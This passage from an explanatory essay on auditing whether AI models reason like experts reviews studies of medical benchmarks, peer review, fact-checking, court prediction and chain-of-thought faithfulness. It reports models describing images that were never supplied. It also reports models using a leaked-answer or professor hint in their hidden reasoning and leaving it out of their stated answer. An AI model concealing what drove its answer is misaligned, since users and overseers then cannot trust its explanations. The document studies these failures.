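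Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection by computer scientists, but found no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals. In *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek told Physics World that changing the data had made a sizeable difference, while changing the network's architecture had made little.

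### Doctors grade the reasons

Language models can explain their answers, so doctors can check the explanations too. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. They used 207 questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a patient's image and five possible answers. GPT-4V got 81.6% right. Nine doctors, each answering questions in their own specialty, got 77.8% right from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. The difference between GPT-4V and the doctors working from memory was small enough to be chance.

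The doctors then graded GPT-4V's description of the image, its medical knowledge and its reasoning. They found at least one of the three flawed in 60 of its 169 correct answers (35.5%). The description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

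These are flaws in the reasons GPT-4V stated, and the reasoning that produced its answers may have been better or worse. When a second doctor graded 34 of the cases, agreement about the image descriptions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47). Nobody graded the doctors' own explanations, so it is unclear how many of their correct answers would have passed the same inspection.

GPT-4V matched the doctors' accuracy but made mostly different mistakes. This is some evidence, independent of its explanations, that it reached its answers differently. The doctors got 46 questions wrong from memory, and GPT-4V got 38 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both have missed about 8 questions, and they actually both missed 10. That gives an error consistency of about 0.05, barely above chance.

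### When the right answer is missing

Another way to audit a model is to change the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that works out the answer from the case should select the new option, since the original answer is missing.

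All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length, lost the least.

Some of this loss may come from the unusual format. Exam questions usually ask for the best option, and the second-best treatment is often still reasonable. To choose "none", a model has to reject every remaining option as wrong, even if one is only worse than the answer that was removed. Doctors might find this harder too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors.

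Newer models still have this problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on medical questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options, and every model did worse. Some fall is inevitable because removing the options also removes lucky guesses from among them. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%, so guessing could explain about 12 points of the 31-point fall. The rest may come from eliminating bad options, from recognising a familiar question, or from stricter marking of free answers. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, which suggests they had seen many of them before.

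*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) ran a test outside medicine that is closer to what Bedi and colleagues did. It reversed the conditions in rules for maintaining industrial equipment, so that "none of the above" became the only valid answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time and "none of the above" only 21%.

### When the image is missing

A model that correctly answers a question about an X-ray without seeing it must be using something else. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, where guessing would give 20%. Without the images, GPT-4o usually refused to answer, as a good doctor would, and so got only 3.4% right.

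Gu, Fu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, so its earlier success had depended on the familiar set of options. With the image, its accuracy rose to 91%. In another test, they replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was evidently using the image at least some of the time.

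Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The models often described the missing images in detail, and these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. Grading the explanations, as Jin and colleagues did, would not reliably reveal that a model had answered without an image.

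Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions and answers, and those patterns would not help a patient. High verdict agreement on that benchmark is very weak evidence that a system reads X-rays as a radiologist does.

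For images, the gap seems to have narrowed in the best models. Asadi and colleagues' counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions, allow a comparison of two generations of Gemini.

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% |

The images added about 17 points for the older model and 40 for the newer one. *MedRealMM* (2026) also found gains in real online consultations in China, where patients' images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points, in some cases almost doubling them. Models specialised for medicine gained little.

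Even so, it is too early to call the problem solved. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that a text-only model answered 55.3% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, while the best model given the images answered 68.8% correctly. A model that uses images well can also still make up the contents of an image when the upload fails.

### What a fall in score can mean

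Editing a fact in a case always changes the wording too. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer almost as often (14.1%) when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed an earlier audit that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style. After they corrected for the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

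Some biases remain after the correction. Yang and colleagues used the same method on a task where a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies, and found clear gender bias. The direction of the changes mattered there because a bias shifts answers mostly one way, rather than both ways as rewording does.

Someone auditing an emulation of the researcher could use the same control. If removing the statistician from a proposal changes 15% of verdicts, and rewording a sentence about the timetable changes 14%, the auditor has found that the emulation is unstable, but not that it requires a statistician. If removing the statistician nearly always turns an acceptance into a rejection, such a requirement is a much better explanation than instability.

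People are sensitive to wording too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday reasoning problems and found that seemingly arbitrary changes in framing affected the accuracy of both. The problems weren't medical, so we can't use the result to estimate how much accuracy doctors would lose when medical questions are reworded.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors and five older models to decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. Rewriting the cases in a more emotional or colloquial tone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 10 points.

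The rewriting might have changed something medically relevant, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same. Averaged over changes of gender and tone, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. This comparison favours the doctors because it excludes the cases where their majority verdict changed. But that bias doesn't explain why some models lost much more accuracy than others. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, lost only 1.3 points.

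An audit of an emulation needs a similar comparison, in which the researcher judges some of the edited proposals herself. She should see only one version of each proposal, as Gourabathina and colleagues gave each doctor only one version of a case. With only one researcher, the auditor would have to divide the original and edited proposals between her sessions. The auditor would then learn how edits affect her verdicts on average, rather than on any particular proposal.

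## Model and expert reasons compared on the same cases

Audits can show that a system relied on the wrong information, but most don't compare its reasons with an expert's. Some researchers have made that comparison directly by giving an expert and a language model the same case, listing the reasons each one states, and counting the matches. The count means little by itself, because two experts judging the same case also give some different reasons.

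No model in these studies was asked to answer as a particular person, so the results show how closely a capable model's reasons resemble an expert's without any attempt to emulate that expert. The results also cover only stated reasons, which may not be the ones that led to the conclusions.

### How many reasons two experts share

Peer review can provide a good human baseline because journals send the same manuscript to several experts who write their reports independently. Fiske and Fogg reported in 1990 that two reviews of the same manuscript typically had no critical point in common.

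More recent studies have found more overlap. *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of 3,096 papers in Nature journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An automated procedure split each review into separate comments and matched those that made the same point. For the Nature journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment by a given human reviewer, while the overlap between two human reviewers was 28.58%. At ICLR, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. Four people checked 400 of the Nature papers by hand and got similar results, 28% and 25%.

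Nearly all the matches between GPT-4's comments and the human reviews were specific to the paper under review, rather than generic points such as a call for more experiments. Liang and colleagues tested this by comparing the human reviews with GPT-4's comments on a different paper from the same journal and category. The share of comments that matched at least one reviewer fell from 57.55% to 1.13%.

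Overlap also depends on how similar two comments must be to count as the same. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, dealt with this by separating the part of the paper a reviewer criticises, the criticism itself, and the evidence for it. If one reviewer complains that Figure 2 has no error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, they have criticised the same part of the paper for different reasons. Two reviewers who want error bars might still cite different sentences as evidence.

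Kim and colleagues compared human reviews of 82 papers in Nature journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The table shows how many of a human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in other reviews of the same paper.

| Counterpart | In another human's review | In one AI review | In any of three AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the same part of the paper | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
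| Makes the same criticism of it | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

An AI reviewer was more likely than a second human to criticise the same part of the paper as the first human reviewer, but less likely to find the same fault there. Among criticisms of the same part, the second human's matched the first's about 59% of the time (25.8 out of 43.8), and the AI reviewer's about 42% of the time. However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers made about nine on average, so the AI reviewers matched as many human criticisms with fewer attempts.

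Two reviewers with the same standards can write reports that share only a quarter of their points. Suppose a manuscript has 20 faults, and the reviewers would agree about every one of them. If each has time to write up only five, chosen at random, an average of 1.25 faults will appear in both reports, which is 25% of each reviewer's points. Real reviewers don't choose at random, and some faults are more noticeable than others, but comparing two reports can still greatly understate how much the reviewers agree on reasons.

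Experts often disagree on the verdict too. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### Fact-checking 84 false claims

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested whether models that reach an expert's verdict also follow the expert's reasoning. It used 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study that it cites. Each claim was paired with a review from the fact-checking site Health Feedback in which an expert explained why the study doesn't support the claim.

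Ghafoor and colleagues first gave GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 each claim with the full text of the study. Each model had to answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information" and explain its answer. The researchers ran every claim three times and, where possible, picked one explanation from a run that reached the right verdict, which was "incorrect".

Next, GPT-5 turned the experts' and models' explanations into *reasoning graphs*, which break an argument into linked parts. Suppose someone claims that a drug works for everyone, but cites a trial in which it worked for 20 young men. The graph would start with the claim, then go through the trial's participants and result to the premise that other people may respond differently. It would end with one of nine types of fallacy, in this case hasty generalisation. If an explanation identified two fallacies, it became two lines of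 reasoning.

A model's line of reasoning counted as matching the expert's if it ended with the same fallacy and its parts had similar meanings. Three language models rated the similarity from 0 to 5, and the parts had to score at least 3.

Reasoning that doesn't match the expert's can still be a good argument, so the last step was to check the unmatched reasoning. GPT-5 wrote questions about each part and answered them twice, once from the model's explanation and once from the study. One of the researchers compared the answers to see whether the study supported the explanation. The three judges then rated whether the reasoning was relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. Reasoning counted as valid only if it got full marks on both.

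| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| Claims where some reasoning matched the expert's | 32.1% | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Lines of reasoning examined | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| – matched the expert's | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| – different but valid | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| – neither | 18.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B agreed with the experts' verdicts at almost the same rate, but GPT-5 matched the experts' reasoning on twice as many claims. The second row shows shares of all 84 claims, including those where the model gave the wrong verdict. Among the claims a model got right, the share with matching reasoning is at most about 43% for GPT-5, 21% for Qwen3-32B and 19% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's 8.3% in the second row is therefore low partly because it gave many wrong verdicts.

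Some of the model's unmatched reasoning adds to the expert's rather than replacing it. For a claim about hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified only a hasty generalisation, while the model identified both that and a failure to include relevant evidence. The second reason had no match in the expert's explanation but passed the validity checks.

The study had only one expert explanation per claim, so we don't know how often a second fact-checker would match the first, or whether 32.1% is low by comparison. Two fact-checkers might also make the same point but label it differently. The models agreed only moderately with one another about which fallacy a claim contained (kappas of 0.43 to 0.51).

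The three models being tested also served as the judges, and GPT-5 built the graphs, including those of its own explanations. This could have helped GPT-5 if its graphs captured its own phrasing better than the other models'. The one researcher who checked the reasoning against the studies knew which model had written it. When this researcher rechecked the parts that had failed, the share of Qwen3-32B's reasoning that was unmatched but supported by the study rose from 50% to 81%. Independent experts therefore still need to check the finding that most of the unmatched reasoning was valid.

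The verdicts are even weaker evidence of good reasoning. All 84 claims were false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. When Ghafoor and colleagues gave the models the claims without the studies and with different instructions, GPT-5 answered "incorrect" 85% of the time, more often than when it had the study. It could have recognised some claims as well-known falsehoods and reached the right verdict without working out how they misrepresented the studies.

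Ghafoor and colleagues also tested the models on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The rate of matching reasoning was 64.7% for GPT-5, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.8% for Qwen3-32B. Ten claims are too few to tell whether GPT-5 does better on newer claims, but there is no sign that its matches came only from remembering published fact-checks.

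### Similar scores, different criticisms

Reviewing papers is closer to what an emulation of a researcher would do. A review has both a score and a list of criticisms, so one can compare a model's verdict and stated reasons with an expert's on the same paper.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and score them out of 10. Most of the models gave scores that were too high. Llama-3.3-70B's scores, for example, averaged between 1.5 and 2.4 points above those of human reviewers, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4's were much closer, averaging about half a point below the human scores for both years of ICLR in the study.

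But GPT-5.4's criticisms focused less on clarity. When Li and colleagues sorted all the criticisms by topic, the share about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for human reviewers. Nearly all the models criticised clarity less than people did, and several focused more on reproducibility, which is whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. For GPT-5-mini, the share about clarity was 20 points lower than for human reviewers and the share about reproducibility was 10 points higher.

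This gap is better evidence of different considerations than a low overlap between two reports. Two reports can differ just because each reviewer wrote up a random selection of the faults they saw, but such differences would even out over hundreds of papers. A plausible explanation for the gap is that confusing writing slows and frustrates human readers, while a model can process it as quickly as clear writing. If a researcher treats muddled writing as a sign of muddled thinking, an emulation of them with this gap would judge badly written proposals too leniently.

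Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found a similar split. They used 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 on similar topics, of which the conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, its higher honour. For the rejected papers and the posters, the scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from the human average. But the models' reviews more often criticised a paper for lacking comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviews more often criticised computing costs.

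The match in scores also doesn't show that the models agreed with people on individual papers. The test could detect whether a model tended to score higher or lower than people, but a model that overrates some papers and underrates others can still pass. None of the models, which also included Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the talks significantly higher than the posters, whereas the median human score was 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because conferences use their scores to choose the talks.

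A model can also give the same reasons as experts but reach a different verdict. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), three models reviewed 50 ICLR submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers, in the versions the human reviewers had seen. On the ICLR submissions, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human average at 0.62 but were about 2.5 points higher. Llama 4 Scout's scores did not correlate with the human average (−0.01), and it gave rejected papers an average of 8.03 and accepted papers 8.00.

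Fichtl and colleagues also measured how many of the human reviewers' criticisms each model made. GPT-5 made far more of them than another human did, but it also wrote much more, with a median of 36 points per review compared with 11 for people. When the comparison used equal numbers of criticisms, the three models and the human reviewers all fell within a narrow range. So Llama 4 Scout made a fair number of the same criticisms as people, but they had almost no effect on its scores, which comparing the lists of criticisms alone would not have shown.

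The same topic can also count for a paper in one review and against it in another. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) studied 98 health research papers that specialists at a UK university had scored from 1 to 4, using the criteria of the national research assessment. The study used a language model to divide the reviews into points that raised the score and points that lowered it.

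| Topic | Share of experts' score-raising points | Share of the model's score-raising points | Share of experts' score-lowering points | Share of the model's score-lowering points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical impact | 23.7% | 24.2% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| International significance | 22.8% | 11.6% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Amount of evidence | 4.1% | 4.7% | 14.5% | 26.2% |

The model praised papers for their practical impact about as often as the experts did, but rarely marked a paper down for having too little. An analysis that only recorded whether a review mentioned impact would show close agreement. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance for novelty in eight earlier models, which often praised papers for being new but rarely criticised them for not being new enough.

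Preiss and Yang also told the models the experts' score before they wrote their reviews. With this hint, Llama-3.1-405B gave exactly the experts' score on 84% of papers, up from 64%. But when a model had initially scored a paper too high, its review covered only 24% of the experts' reasons for a lower score if the hint corrected the score, and 20% if it didn't. When a model had scored a paper too low, its review covered more than three quarters of the experts' reasons for a higher one. A model can evidently give the right score without grasping the reasons for it.

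These models were fairly old, and the table describes reviews by a small one, Llama-3.1-8B. A stronger model might mark papers down for the right reasons more often. The points in the table also depend on another model's labels, which nobody has yet checked against an expert's.

### Predicting a human rights court

The European Court of Human Rights publishes detailed reasons for its judgments, so researchers can compare both a model's reasoning and its prediction with the court's. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent cases about freedom of expression and asked it to explain how the court should reason and to predict whether the court would find a violation.

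In these cases the court considers in turn whether the state interfered with someone's freedom of expression and, if so, whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three law students compared GPT-5.4's answers with the court's assessment and rated how thoroughly the model had dealt with each of these four questions, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

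The students rated 60 answers to 22 cases. The ratings barely correlated with whether the prediction was right (r = 0.08, p = 0.55). Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those with incorrect predictions averaged 4.20. An expert's step-by-step instructions raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 but didn't improve the predictions.

Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. That seems right for this test, because the court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been about as accurate as GPT-5.4, which was right 77% to 82% of the time, depending on its instructions. But the study is weak evidence that good reasoning and correct predictions are unrelated in general. Even if the 60 answers had been independent, a correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with a true value between about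 −0.2 and 0.3, and they were not independent because they came from only 22 cases.

The ratings were also too similar to be very informative. Most were near the top of the scale, and the students' agreement on exact ratings was barely better than chance (0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If the differences between ratings are mostly noise, we shouldn't expect them to correlate with anything else.

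The faulty reasoning is clearer in *Tergek v. Türkiye*, which concerned restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. In one answer, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have been enough for a violation, but GPT-5.4 went on to the later questions without predicting a violation on that ground. The court had accepted that the interference was lawful because neither side disputed this in their submissions, which GPT-5.4 hadn't seen.

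GPT-5.4's answer also left out the practical problem that decided the case, even though it went through all four of the court's questions. People can hide messages among large numbers of loose pages, and it would be unreasonable to make prison staff check them all. Officially published books don't pose this problem.

Comparing the evidence wouldn't have revealed this kind of gap either. GPT-5.4 cited 81% to 86% of the factual paragraphs available to it that the court had relied on. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the court cited about 13. A system that cites nearly everything will include most of the evidence the expert relied on, even if it doesn't identify which evidence was most important.

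Raina and colleagues also had three language models rate the answers. The models' ratings agreed with one another much better than the students' did (0.41 compared with 0.09), but correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Because the students' ratings were noisy, these results don't prove that the models were wrong, but they do show that agreement among several model judges, like those in the fact-checking study, can't replace a check against people. Kim and colleagues checked their model judge against people on 164 pairs of criticisms, and for 92.7% of the pairs it was right about whether the two criticisms matched.

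### A defect or a second sound route

A model's reasons are sometimes good even when they differ from an expert's. In the fact-checking study, about 77% of GPT-5's unmatched reasoning counted as valid. Kim and colleagues offer better evidence because they had 45 scientists, rather than other models, judge the individual criticisms. No human reviewer had raised 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also raised. The criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

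The AI reviewers did better than people in some respects. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, highly significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. Making GPT-5.2's criticisms match that reviewer's more closely could have made its reviews less useful.

Differences between reviewers can be valuable. Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that low agreement among expert reviewers need not discredit peer review, because some of the disagreement is appropriate. An editor who sends a paper to a statistician and a biologist hopes they will notice different things. AI reviewers may notice different things from human reviewers partly because they read more of the paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that AI reviewers draw many of their criticisms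 from appendices, and a busy human reviewer may never open a long appendix.

However, other differences were plainly defects. Only 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer, and the other two models scored lower still. Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: not knowing a subfield's normal methods, losing track of information across long files, and exaggerating minor problems. Someone using an AI copy of an expert might therefore need a safeguard against mistakes about what is normal in the field, even though the expert herself is unlikely to need one.

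The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. Two criticisms picked at random, one from each of two reviews of the same paper, match 20.9% of the time when both reviewers are AI systems and 3.4% of the time when both are human. The limit of five criticisms may explain part of this, since it leaves room only for the most prominent faults. But agreement among three AI reviewers is much weaker evidence for a criticism than agreement among three people.

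Whether a different but sound reason is good enough depends on what the verdict is for. A fact-checker who wants to know whether a claim is false can use any valid argument, and a second one adds support. An emulation of a researcher also has to match her reasons. If she rejects a proposal for its missing control and the emulation rejects it for its small sample, both have a good reason, but they may disagree about a later proposal with only one of these faults.

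The emulation may also count a missing control against a proposal but not have mentioned it, just as the two reviewers wrote up different selections of the same 20 faults. One could check by showing each the other's reasons. If the researcher says she would also have rejected the proposal for its small sample, and the emulation's response treats the missing control the same way, they may well have the same standards. If she says the sample is small but doesn't matter for a pilot study, they weigh sample size differently. Either answer could be wrong about what drives the verdicts, so the next step would be to give both a proposal whose only fault is a small sample.

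## What written reasoning shows, and what training on it changes

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Comparing that text with an expert's reasoning would measure reason agreement directly if the text reliably showed how the model reached its answer. But the text may leave out whatever produced the answer, or contain mistakes that readers miss because the answer is correct. Training an emulation on an expert's written reasoning might bring its reasons closer to the expert's, or might only teach it to write like the expert.

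### Correct answers with faulty steps

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. The count includes any false claim, even one that the model later corrected or that did not affect the answer.

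Most of the 24 errors were harmless. Eight were in passages that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that happened not to change the result. For example, one model wrongly described the phase of a wave when the question was only about its amplitude. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, about 1% of the correct ones.

One of these two questions was whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is put on a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" because the *amplitude* goes down. That is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too. The other question was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model assumed that two of the values were equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still right because both are below 14. With a threshold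 of 11.8, the same assumption would have given the wrong count, and the question would have been a diagnostic case.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Three small models reached 50% to 69% of their correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports lower rates. People checked a larger model's solutions to school maths problems and found mistakes in the reasoning behind 3% to 20% of the correct answers, depending on how the model was trained.

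| | Yeadon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Advani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | three leading models | one model with 70 billion parameters, trained in several ways | three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Questions | hard physics | school maths | school maths, science and general knowledge |
| What counts as flawed | any false claim | any major mistake | an average step score below 0.8 |
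| Graders | physicists, two language models and the lead author | people | three language models |
| Correct answers with flawed reasoning | 16% | 3–20% | 50–69% |

Small models make more mistakes, so size is probably part of the explanation. The questions could also matter. Some of Advani's were multiple choice, which a model can get right by guessing, while Yeadon and colleagues used only questions that required an exact answer. But guessing can't be the main reason, because Advani found flaws slightly more often in school maths (55%) than in the multiple-choice science questions (51%). Flaws were most common (68%) on questions that require combining several facts, where a model may remember the answer but get the connecting facts wrong.

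The definition of a flaw doesn't explain the gap either. Advani's graders gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and a solution passed or failed on its average. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and fails, but a ten-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.9 and passes. The 24 flawed physics solutions had a median of ten steps, so many of them would probably have passed Advani's test.

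Grading errors may account for much of it. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on competition maths that people had already marked, and found them imperfect at finding faulty steps. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the faulty steps, and about 18% of the steps it flagged were sound. GPT-5.4 did considerably better. Advani's graders were older and weaker models, though they had easier material to grade. Even occasional false alarms add up over several steps. If graders wrongly fail one sound step in ten, they will mark about a third of flawless four-step solutions as flawed.

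In the physics study, the human graders and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. The 16% is therefore uncertain, but it seems a better guide to strong models than Advani's figures. Outright bad arguments for correct verdicts may be fairly rare in an emulation built on such a model, at least on questions with definite answers.

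### Checkers who already know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight language models to check the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's answer was wrong, giving the models the correct answer raised the share they flagged by 30 percentage points. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, the share they flagged went from about 52% to 44%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Having the correct answer apparently helped the models check a solution's conclusion but did little to help them check its reasoning.

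In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the checkers that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The checkers then flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. They passed some solutions whose errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a checker given no answer had found the exact step where a solution first went wrong. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the checkers passed 98 of those 177.

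The opposite manipulation also misled the checkers. When Yeadon and colleagues paired a sound solution with a wrong answer labeled as correct, the checkers flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often, usually identifying a valid step in the middle of the argument as the error.

Someone checking an emulation's reasoning should read it before seeing the researcher's verdict. It is reasonable to be more suspicious of an argument whose conclusion is wrong, but a checker who already knows her verdict may end up measuring verdict agreement twice. They might pass a poor argument because the emulation agreed with her about the proposal, or invent faults in a good argument because it disagreed.

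### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Advani gives an example of a model that is right for the wrong reasons. To find 15% of 80, it multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model can't have got 12 from the multiplication it wrote down. Usually the written reasoning has no such error to reveal this. A model can write a flawless argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

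Researchers test for this by giving a model a question along with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model would otherwise have chosen A and now chooses B, the hint helped cause its answer. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran this experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models write a long "thinking" text before writing a shorter answer for the user. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, and collected 10,506 responses in which the model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to.

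| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only about 33%. The gap varied widely between models. Across 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its thinking text 93% of the time but never in its answer. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking but left it out of its answer in only about 20% of cases.

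Where models mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint. They mentioned a professor's opinion in both their thinking text and their answer 59% of the time. When the hint was information they weren't supposed to have, such as a leaked answer, 63% of responses mentioned it only in the thinking text. Young hypothesizes that this is because developers reward these models for their answers, where mentioning a leaked answer might look bad, while nothing discourages the models from mentioning it in their thinking.

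These figures only roughly measure how honest the models are about their reasons, because Young searched the texts for keywords, which for the professor hint were "professor", "expert" and "authority". A model that writes "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers B has mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The professor hint had the lowest acknowledgment rate of all the hints, at 54%, although the keyword search had found a mention of it in nearly every case.

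Young's count also includes every response that matched the hint's wrong answer, though a model may sometimes have made that mistake unaided. If so, the 11.8% that never mentioned the hint would overstate how often models hid its influence. The rate can also vary for the same model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models and found that the result depended on how and where they received the cue.

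*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out a limit that applies even to a perfect version of this experiment. When a model answers first and explains afterwards, it produces the explanation in a separate computation. If the explanation omits the hint, that computation may have had no access to the hint's influence, or it may have used it without naming it. The text would look the same in either case. More persistent questioning of an emulation could therefore help only if the information is there to find.

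An auditor could still use the method on an emulation of the researcher. They could take proposals it accepts and add only that the team belongs to the rival laboratory she dislikes. If the emulation now rejects many of them and cites sample size each time, sample size is not its real reason. It might be copying her accurately, since she may also blame the sample size.

### Which steps readers think mattered

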